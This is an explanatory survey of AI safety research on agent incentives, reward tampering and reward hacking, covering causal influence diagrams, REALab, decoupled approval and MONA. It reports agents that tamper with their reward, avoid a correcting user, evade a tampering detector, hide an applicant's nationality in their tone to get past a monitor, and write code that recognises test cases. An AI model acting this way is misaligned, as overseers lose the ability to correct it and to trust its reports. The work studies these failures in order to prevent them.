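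A user labelled "persuadable" sees provocative posts and clicks on an average of 62 per 100. If the user saw the same posts but held the opinions that neutral posts would have produced, the average would be 30. The recommender therefore gets 32 of its 62 clicks by changing opinions. The test provably never misses such an incentive. If no chain of arrows leads from the decision to $X$, then $X$ has the same value whatever the agent decides. If none leads from $X$ to the utility, the value of $X$ doesn't affect the score. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal, so the agent has no such incentive.

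| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model of opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influenced opinions | Does not apply | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks | Does not apply | No | Yes | Yes |

A "yes" in the table means that some choice of probabilities would produce the incentive, and a "no" means that none would. Everitt and colleagues proved this for both answers in all four tests. Others had already proved it for the "no" answers in the value of information test.

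### Removing an incentive

Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. In the new diagram, the arrows into the utility node come from the posts and the model, not from the user's influenced opinions. The recommender therefore has no instrumental control incentive over those opinions and would gain nothing by controlling them. It still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, and so to show posts that suit the user.

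In the invented case, the model predicts 40 clicks for neutral posts and 30 for provocative ones, because it assumes the user stays moderate. The recommender then shows everyone neutral posts. Real clicks fall from 51 to 40 per 100 because the recommender no longer polarises anyone.

An incentive can also be harmless if the agent never has the means to act on it. Everitt and Ortega's 2019 paper applies this to a system that answers questions about the future and earns reward when its answers prove correct. If people trust the system, a prediction that a company will go bankrupt could scare off its investors and cause the bankruptcy. Stuart Armstrong had proposed tossing a biased coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer, but the system's reward is always 0. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system later earns 1 if it proves correct and −1 if it doesn't. Heads removes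 the arrows into the reward, and tails removes the arrow from the answer to the world, so no chain runs from the answer through the world to the reward.

### What came from universal AI, and what did not

The diagrams still address universal AI's central question of what an optimal agent would do. Everitt and Ortega's paper acknowledges that real agents are almost never perfectly rational. Like Everitt's earlier work on self-modification, it treats perfect rationality as a limit that suggests what real agents strive for, citing Legg and Hutter's paper on universal intelligence.

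AIXI starts with every computable world and weights them by simplicity, but in this approach a person draws one graph, and the conclusions hold whatever the probabilities are. Pearl supplied the theory of causal graphs. The decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed influence diagrams to help people make better decisions, and Everitt and his colleagues used them to predict what a machine would do. Ortega, the second author of the founding paper, took his doctorate at Cambridge, not under Hutter. Everitt and Hutter had taken a step towards this approach in 2018, but their causal graphs had no decision or utility nodes, so the two needed separate theorems to work out the agent's behaviour. In 2019 they applied influence diagrams to reward tampering.

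The drawback of this added generality is that the analyst has to get the graph right. Players of *Super Mario World* have found sequences of moves that make the game run any program they like. A designer who drew a graph of the game would probably leave out an arrow from the moves to the game's code, and the test for instrumental control would then miss the danger. Value of control is too broad as a prediction, but it is useful here because it shows what the agent would want to influence if it found a way.

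The tests also can't compare the strength of incentives. They flag an incentive to influence opinions whether manipulation gets the recommender 32 extra clicks or 0.01. They assume that an agent reasons from causes to effects, so they don't apply to agents that treat their own choice as evidence about what a copy will choose, as in Meulemans and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma.

The four tests cover only one agent making one decision. An analyst can apply them to several decisions by treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision, or by fixing the agent's later choices in advance, but neither approach works well when several agents respond to one another. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) provides a framework for several agents and decisions, but mentions extending the incentive tests only as a hope for future work.

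### Ignoring one path to the reward

The redesigned recommender is one case of a more general technique. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily write a good reward for it and an agent could easily harm it on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few people would want a company to decide which beliefs deserve a reward. The technique is to train the agent only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part.

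They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path beside a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the long way | Reward 1, ends | Reward 1, ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, ends |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person into the river and then collects a reward of 10. Under a path-specific objective, the agent scores its plans as if the person stayed on the path, so it gains nothing by barging and takes the long way for a reward of 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent sees this and takes the short way. It adapts to changes in the delicate part without causing them on purpose. A simple penalty for barging would also work here, but designers can't write one when they don't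 know which outcomes are bad.

To calculate the objective, designers need an estimate of how the delicate part would have developed by itself. They can simulate a policy they trust, write a rule for how that part develops naturally, or freeze it at its current value, as the 2021 redesign does with opinions. Over more than one step, experiments alone usually can't establish the right estimate, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

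Farquhar and colleagues tested all three methods in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. Each method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed users the same topics. Removing the incentive only makes an agent safe if the side effects of its other behaviour are harmless, and they have no general way to prove this. Their result considerably weakens the case for the 2021 redesign, because real users' opinions may well drift in the same way.

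*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects the distinction between means and side effects to intention. It proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. So the recommender with the new reward may still change opinions, but not intentionally.

### Finding the agent by experiment

The redesign had another problem, which the diagram could not show. It is safe only if the model predicts what the original user would click on. Everitt and Carey's paper warned of this and suggested training the model on posts offered one at a time. But companies usually train such models on past clicks, which already reflect the changes in users' opinions. In the invented example, a model trained this way would predict 62 clicks for provocative posts to users labelled "persuadable", and the recommender would go back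 to polarising them. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) noted that the safe and unsafe versions have the same diagram, which "casts doubt" on conclusions drawn from diagrams alone.

Paul Christiano, who had worked on learning from human preferences at OpenAI, raised a related objection in 2019. Some RL systems combine an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. An analyst could reasonably draw the critic as the only agent, with accurate prediction as its goal. The test then finds no incentive to influence the world, although the whole system clearly tries to. The actor and critic are two agents with different goals, and single-agent tests don't apply to them. If the analyst draws the whole system as one agent, the test finds the incentive.

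Kenton and colleagues wanted to replace the analyst's judgement with experiments. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right finds the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse can learn this, it will start going left. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe became wider, so it is not an agent.

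For each variable, their algorithm adds a second node representing the rule that determines it, such as how slippery the ice is. It then changes these rules one at a time and records which other rules change in response. To separate goals from means, it cuts a variable off from its effects. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it finds the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that position matters to it only as a means. Kenton and colleagues proved that the algorithm recovers the correct diagram if, among other conditions, every agent responds optimally to each change.

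Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, since it would keep doing the same thing if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently. A trained RL policy with fixed weights usually isn't an agent either, but its training process is. In 2018, Orseau and others had proposed a definition closer to Solomonoff's work, in which an agent is a system whose behaviour has a shorter description in terms of some objective. Kenton and colleagues objected that this fails for a single yes-or-no choice, which is already as short as it can be, and may count the rock as an agent. Their own method relies less on the analyst, but someone still has to choose the variables and carry out many changes.

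### Must a capable agent have a model of the world?

Some critics doubted that causal methods were practical, because people rarely know the true causal model of a complicated system. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) argued that a sufficiently robust agent must have learned such a model, and that people can extract it. Their agent chooses well after any of a large set of changes to its environment, knowing what has changed but without practising in the changed environment. They proved that, for almost all decision problems of the kind they studied, the agent's choices determine the causal model of everything that affects its utility.

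The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose the agent earns 1 for correctly guessing whether a hidden variable is on or off, and the variable is naturally on 20% of the time. Someone then forces it on with probability $\lambda$ and tells the agent the value of $\lambda$. The variable is now on with probability $\lambda + 0.2(1-\lambda)$, which reaches one half at $\lambda = 0.375$, so an optimal agent starts guessing "on" at that point. An observer who sees only that the agent's guess changes at 0.375 can calculate the 20%. Repeating this while forcing other variables to particular values reveals how they affect one another.

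If the agent isn't optimal, the recovered model is approximate. When the agent falls only slightly short of optimal, the model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that a good causal model is enough to choose well after such changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, so needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

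Their theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, which no existing system does. It also excludes cases where the agent's decision affects the environment, though they think they can remove this restriction. The exclusion limits the theorem's use for incentive analysis, because an instrumental control incentive exists only where the decision affects the environment.

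Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, dealt with agents that do act on their environment. Their agent can pursue many goals, each a series of up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The algorithm makes it choose between two incompatible goals, and its first action shows which one it is more likely to achieve. From many such choices, the algorithm estimates the probability $P$ that an action in one state leads to another. The estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

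$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an event with a true probability of 0.5 and an agent at least 90% as successful as the best possible, the error is at most 0.24 if $n = 11$ and 0.075 if $n = 101$. For an agent only 10% as successful as the best possible, the 0.075 limit requires $n = 901$. Even an agent that pursues long goals unreliably must therefore have accurate knowledge of the world. The relative error can still be large for rare events, so a highly capable agent may not have learned about an unlikely accident. Agents that care only about the immediate results of their actions need no world model, and Richens and colleagues proved that nobody could recover one from their choices.

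They also tested a simpler version of the algorithm on a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but as they learned to pursue longer goals, the average error still shrank at about the rate the theorem predicts.

These results give safety researchers a possible way to obtain the graph that incentive analysis needs. However, the 2025 theorem shows only that an agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state of the world. The recovered model does not always show which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. An agent needs this causal knowledge to adapt to new environments, but not to pursue new goals in the same environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues this work with theorems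 about decisions under uncertainty.

### Do language models pursue their goals?

Researchers have also applied the diagrams to language models. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has a language-model agent draw a causal influence diagram of its task before acting and revise it as it works, which lets people check its reasoning. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the diagrams to define the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

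The incentive tests, however, describe an optimal agent, and a language model may ignore an incentive that an optimal agent would act on. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities to achieve a given goal. They define goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0},$$

where $R$ is the model's average score, $R_0$ the score from random choices and $R_c$ the score it would get by making full use of its abilities. A weak model can therefore be fully goal-directed.

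They estimated $R_c$ by testing each ability separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, using measurements with random errors. A separate test shows how accurately it can measure a block when that is its only job. If random towers average 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.2 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.6. (These numbers are invented.)

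Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they measured the blocks too few times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only a little. The scores are weak evidence about current systems, because much more capable models have since replaced all eight and the study left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. The distinction between ability and effort is still useful, because a model that fails to pursue a harmful goal may lack either one.

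Scores like these come from behaviour, which doesn't settle what a model is aiming at, because a model with bad goals could behave well whenever that served them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore also examined a model's internal activity. They had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B move one step at a time through small mazes. They could decode a rough map from its activations, with its position and the goal, as well as some of its planned moves. Its actions were broadly consistent with what they decoded.

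The model's behaviour also differed from what a diagram would predict. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, an optimal agent would have had no incentive to pick up the key. The model still did so in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

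## What if an agent can tamper with its own reward?

An RL agent can raise its reward by doing its task better, but it may also be able to do so by changing the process that produces the reward. Researchers call this reward tampering or, in older papers, wireheading. In a 1954 experiment, rats that could press a button to stimulate their own pleasure centres soon forgot to eat and sleep.

Ring and Orseau had used their delusion box to show that an ideal reward-maximiser would tamper with its reward once it was confident enough that it could. From 2016 on, Everitt, Hutter and DeepMind's safety team looked for agents that could learn from reward without having a reason to fake it.

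### Reward as evidence about a goal

One way to remove the incentive to tamper is to build an agent that scores the state of the world instead of its reward. A chess program like this gains nothing by making its sensors falsely report a win, because its score depends on the actual position. But someone has to specify by hand which states are good, and nobody knows how to do that for a goal like making people happy.

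Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to combine the two approaches. Their agent assumes that there is a true utility function it doesn't know, and uses the rewards it receives as evidence about what that function is. This isn't enough by itself, because an agent can also fake evidence. In their example, a chess agent considers two candidate utility functions:

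| Candidate | Probability | Value of a neutral position | Value of a lost game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the agent can also set its sensor to report a reward of 1. If it loses on purpose and sees a 1, it rules out candidate A, which gives a lost game −1, and concludes that B is correct and that losing was worth 1. Staying in the neutral position is worth 0, so the agent prefers to lose and fake the reward. Everitt and Hutter proved that an agent of this kind values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser does.

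Their remedy restricts which actions the agent may take. For each state it might reach, the agent calculates the probability that its sensor will show a given reward and the probability that this reward is correct under its current beliefs about the utility function. It may take an action only if the two probabilities are equal. Here, faking makes a reward of 1 certain, but the agent believes a lost game has only a 1/3 chance of deserving that reward, so the rule forbids faking. With a working sensor, losing has an expected value of $\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(1) = -\tfrac13$, so the agent tries not to lose.

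The rule is based on the idea that deciding to look should not change what you expect to find. Seeing milk in the fridge tells you that there is milk, but deciding to open the fridge does not, unless you also hold a picture of milk in front of your eyes. Under the rule, an action's value depends only on the states it leads to and the agent's current beliefs about utility, so the designers don't have to list the ways an agent could tamper.

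In a toy simulation with 20 states, an ordinary RL agent always chose a state where a faulty sensor showed the maximum reward, while the restricted agent was almost always limited to states with working sensors. The theory covers only an agent that acts once and receives one reward. The designers must also give it initial beliefs about utility that match its reward predictions wherever the sensors work, and Everitt and Hutter left open how to do this for a realistic agent.

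### When the reward signal is wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats tampering as one of several ways an agent can see the wrong reward. In its model, every state has a true reward and an observed reward, and a corruption function determines the observed reward from the true one. The function can represent a bug, a broken sensor, a deceived supervisor or a hijacked signal. One example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The paper measures an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than an agent that knew the world from the start.

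If rewards can be corrupted in every possible way, no agent can do well in every world. For every world there is a mirror world in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes to match, so that the agent observes exactly the same rewards in both. An agent that earns 70 in true reward over 100 steps in one world will act the same way in the mirror world and earn 30 there. Any agent therefore earns no more than 50 in at least one of the two. In general, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The robot cannot tell whether the false rewards are those for the shower or those for baking cakes.

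To get further, the theorists assumed that at most $q$ states are corrupt, that many states give high reward, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Even under these assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward may settle in a corrupt state for good. An agent that uses reward only as evidence, as Everitt and Hutter had proposed but without their restriction, may do the same. After exploring, it cannot tell which states are corrupt, so it settles on whichever observed reward looks best to it, and that reward may be false. If ten states might be corrupt, both agents can lose 0.9 of the possible 1 at every step. Everitt and colleagues conclude that treating reward as evidence is "no magic bullet".

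More varied feedback helps much more. In ordinary RL, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no other evidence to correct a reward that looks too high. Everitt and colleagues call feedback "decoupled" if the agent can learn about one state while in another. For example, the robot can ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is a good use of its time. They proved that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can check each state from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states, where $q$ is the maximum number of corrupt states. If at most two states are corrupt, checking from five is enough, because at least three of the five reports will be correct.

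Occasional careful evaluations by people could meet this condition, and so could stories, which describe situations far from the agent's own. Watching a person act may not, because their actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. The proof also assumes that the errors depend on where the agent is, so it doesn't cover a person who is wrong about a state no matter where the agent is.

When better feedback isn't available, the agent can limit the damage by not optimising too hard. Jessica Taylor of MIRI had proposed "quantilisation", in which an agent picks at random among good options instead of taking the best. Here, the agent explores, lists every state whose observed reward is above some threshold, and chooses one of them at random. With $|S|$ states and the best threshold, its regret per step is at most

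$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2.$$

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, that comes to about 0.06. Randomness helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones an optimiser chooses. In a boat-racing game from 2016, an agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent that accepted a 20% lower score could have chosen among many winning strategies.

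Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid, using software that Hutter's group helped develop for experiments with universal agents. Goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and empty tiles 0.1. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
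| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning that favours better actions without always taking the best | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and observed an average reward of 0.92, but it would have earned more true reward by standing on an empty tile. The same was true of the quantilising agent when there was one goal tile and its threshold was 0.8, the value the theory recommends. Quantilising helps when good options outnumber corrupt ones, but even then the results varied widely from run to run. The general version of the algorithm, for worlds where an agent can't stay in one place, has to evaluate every policy and is far too slow to use.

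### Rocks and diamonds

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to identify which designs give an agent a reason to tamper. They distinguish two forms of tampering. An agent tampers with its reward function if it changes the program that calculates the reward, or the feedback people use to correct that program. It tampers with the inputs if it feeds the unchanged program false information, as with a delusion box. The boat that circled in the lagoon did neither, because it exploited a badly chosen score without changing how the game calculated it.

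Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there, but the first version of the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The grid also contains two tiles that represent the function's settings, and the agent can step on them to switch the reward for a rock or a diamond between −1 and 1.

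| Design | What the agent maximises | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard RL | Whatever reward it will observe | Sets both rewards to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, planning for its own changes | Reward by today's function, given that a corrected successor would act differently | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignoring its own changes | Reward by today's function, as if it would never change | Doesn't avoid the user, leaves the tiles alone and collects diamonds |
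| Direct learning | What the user really wants, with the user's corrections as evidence | Goes to the user at once, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual function | Reward by the function that would exist if it had followed a harmless fixed policy | Predicts that the function would pay for diamonds, and collects them |

Jürgen Schmidhuber, also of IDSIA, had proposed in 2007 that an agent able to rewrite itself should judge the future by its current reward function. Such an agent gains nothing by stepping on the tiles, because the new settings don't affect how it scores the future now. But if it considers that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks, it has a reason to keep away from the user. The realistic agent in the earlier work on self-modification reasons this way. An agent that ignores changes to itself works like a safely interruptible one, so it has no reason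 to avoid correction. Everitt and colleagues think the better choice depends on whether designers worry more about accidents to the reward function or about being unable to change it.

Unlike the others, the two designs in the last rows of the table can prepare for a correction before it comes, but both have weaknesses. The designers of a direct learner have to give it an accurate account of how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. It may also try to learn faster by unpleasant means, such as interrogating the user. The counterfactual agent ignores any correction that the user wouldn't have made under the harmless policy.

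In a second grid, the agent can tamper with its inputs. It sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. By visiting certain tiles, the agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees, like pictures taped to a camera lens. A standard agent covers its view with fake diamonds and then goes to the goal area.

One solution is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations. The function could give a reward only if the agent goes up one step, then right, and then stops. This works in the example, but anyone who could write such a function could have programmed the route instead. Bill Hibbard's alternative is to base the reward on what the agent believes rather than what its camera shows. An agent that taped a picture to its own lens would still know where the real diamond is. But the reward function has to interpret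 the agent's beliefs correctly, which is difficult because they may be numbers inside a neural network.

The diagrams prove only that, under stated assumptions, an agent has no incentive to tamper. One assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. None of the designs helps if the reward function is wrong for other reasons and nobody corrects it. Still, the work made clear that a general remedy has to address the incentive to tamper. Everitt and colleagues expect a capable enough agent to get around most locks and encryption.

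### Blocks that store the reward

In most simulations, tampering can't occur because nothing in the simulated world can affect the channel that carries the reward to the agent. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a three-dimensional world without this protection. It stores the reward in the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw like any other object. One block marks the starting point, and the simulator moves the other to record each new reward. Moving the recording block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the starting block corrupts every reading from then on.

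The researchers intended developers to test agent designs in REALab before using them where tampering is possible. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also step on a sensor that unlocks a room with a large apple worth 10, but taking that apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first.

A companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), used this world to test a practical version of decoupled feedback. A supervisor scores each action by how good it looks in the long run, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. This removes any reason to set up a chance to tamper later, but an action that corrupts its own score as the agent takes it can still get a high score. Uesato and colleagues therefore have the agent draw two actions independently from its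 policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer.

Suppose an agent chooses equally often between collecting an apple and pushing a block. In this invented example, the supervisor scores the apple at 2 and pushing at 0, but pushing the block also raises the reading by 10. An agent that learns about the action it has just taken sees 2 for the apple and 10 for pushing, so it learns to push. With decoupled approval, the agent has pushed the block half the time whichever action it asks about, which adds an average of 5 to both readings. The average reading is then 7 for the apple and 5 for pushing. This gap of 2 matches the gap between the supervisor's scores, so the agent learns to collect apples.

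| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard RL | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard RL with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval only, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval only, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard RL with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

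The agent with a secure reward had no reason to tamper, so its 6% tampering rate probably reflects accidental contact with the blocks. The best decoupled agent tampered no more often than that. Most of the improvement came from approval and the one-step horizon, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. Agents trained on approval alone didn't seek out the blocks, but if they came across one on the way to an apple, they threw it to raise their score before carrying on.

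The detector's failure is the most instructive. On a standard RL agent from outside its training data, the detector caught every episode of tampering. But when Uesato and colleagues trained an agent with the detector's penalty, the agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time. It tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

The experiment's conditions favoured decoupled approval, because the supervisor was a network trained with a secure reward and had already learned the long-term value of each action. Each result also comes from only two training runs. The proof requires tampering to shift all answers in a given situation by the same amount. Pushing a block does this, but persuading a person to like one particular action does not.

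### Do trained agents aim at reward?

Almost all of this theory describes agents whose goal is reward, and researchers disagree about whether training produces such agents. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would pursue reward. Their agent has to infer its goal from what it observes. A large reward is meant to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, but the agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself.

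For example, a kitchen robot might earn a reward of 1 whenever its camera shows a clean kitchen. All its experience fits two explanations equally well: its goal is a clean kitchen, or its goal is to receive the 1. If it sticks a photograph of a clean kitchen over the lens, the 1 still arrives, as the second explanation predicts. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation could ever refute that explanation. An agent that takes it seriously has a reason to intervene in its own reward.

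In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and colleagues wrote that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Ring and Orseau's work suggests that tampering might be so dangerous because an agent that has taken control of its reward still has to stop anyone from taking it back. Cohen and colleagues also discuss several remedies, including short planning horizons, quantilisation and learning by imitation, but have concerns about each.

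Alex Turner, who had written a doctorate on the theory of RL, argued the opposite in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In his view, reward shapes an agent during training, but that doesn't make it the agent's goal. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computation led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later discovers how the button works, it has no reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened a wish for it to be pressed. The robot may even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to stop caring about rubbish.

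Turner considers two objections. The first is that theorems show RL algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward. He replies that these theorems assume the agent tries everything, and that by the same logic a learning algorithm could force a person to cross the world to take drugs. The second is that training selects agents that earn a lot of reward. Turner agrees, but replies that it selects equally for everything that accompanies reward in training, such as clearing up rubbish, and that evolution selected for reproduction without producing animals that have it as their main goal. He accepts that AIXI would tamper with its reward, writing that it "will always kill you and then wirehead forever", but he knows of no real training method that has AIXI as its limit.

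An early commenter agreed that trained policies probably don't purely optimise anything, but was sceptical of the rest, since training does search for policies that earn a lot of reward. Others objected that some systems plan explicitly for reward. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, searches through future positions for the moves most likely to win. Turner added a note in 2023 that his essay concerns policy-gradient methods without such planning. He later also conceded that RL could strengthen thoughts about reward that a language model already has. His robot starts training with no concept of reward, whereas a language model has been trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that chase it, before RL begins.

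After this narrowing, the two positions are largely compatible. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that reasons about what its goal is and plans accordingly, while Turner describes a network whose habits come from training. The important disagreement is about systems in between, such as modern language models, which are trained with policy gradients but also reason at length about what their task requires.

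### Reward hacking in language models

Researchers have mostly seen reward hacking in language models, a wider term for earning reward in ways the designers wouldn't want. Models trained on human ratings tell users what they want to hear. Frontier models of 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often cut corners on coding tasks, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. In Everitt's terms, these models were gaming a flawed reward without touching the process that calculated it.

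Tampering itself has been much rarer. In 2024, Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it a chance to rewrite its reward function. The model did so in only a tiny fraction of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this in favour of his view, and it does suggest that learning to game a task rarely turns into a pursuit of reward for its own sake. But Anthropic never rewarded the model for doing this, so the few cases were spontaneous.

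None of this shows what the models are aiming for, because a model seeking reward and a model trying to look as if it has finished the task would both cheat on a test. Their written reasoning doesn't show it either, since a model that writes about "getting reward" may just mean doing well. Turner proposes a better test, which would give a model a clear choice between reward without the completed task and the completed task without reward. An agent that reliably chose the reward without being told to would be the kind that Cohen and colleagues describe.

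### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

DeepMind's later work tries to make tampering unprofitable whatever the model is aiming at. Sebastian Farquhar, who had earlier worked on path-specific objectives, led a study of reward hacks that take several steps, in which an early action prepares a later reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent on one step at a time. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary RL credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits an action $a$ in a state $s$ only with

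$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer. An agent that prepares a hack for later gets no credit when the hack succeeds.

The argument uses Everitt and his colleagues' incentive analysis. By their test, an ordinary RL agent can have an instrumental control incentive over all future states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only over the present state and its rewards. The redesigned recommender that earned reward for predicted clicks is a special case of MONA.

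Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against ordinary RL with the same rewards in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary RL, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better.

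In the second setting, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues generated data in which nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary RL stopped mentioning it but scored higher than anyone could without knowing it, because it had learned to hide the information in its tone. Given identical applications from a Welsh and an English applicant, it described the English applicant's finances more critically and rejected that application. When Farquhar and colleagues swapped the nationalities, this model's score collapsed, while the MONA model's score stayed at roughly the best possible without nationality.

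The third setting was a grid in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the episode when a box went in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box, pushed in the other, and then pushed in the first as well. A MONA agent didn't do this, even when the overseer's judgements were noisy. When they were very noisy, though, it could do the task only if it planned a little further ahead.

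The source of the approval matters. In one variation on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and measuring how well it did. The hack returned, because the model being trained learned to pass the nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summary. Any scheme that judges an action by its actual results has this problem, so a MONA overseer has to judge a step by whether it looks like a good idea beforehand.

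MONA does not prevent hacks that take one step. The model in the coding task could still write a program that recognises the test cases, and a model can still flatter the person who approves its actions. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from RL. If a model acquires a goal in some other way, it may pursue a long hack that its training never rewarded. The language-model experiments had only two steps and used a model that is now far from the frontier, so they show that the mechanism works but give little evidence of how well it would work at scale.

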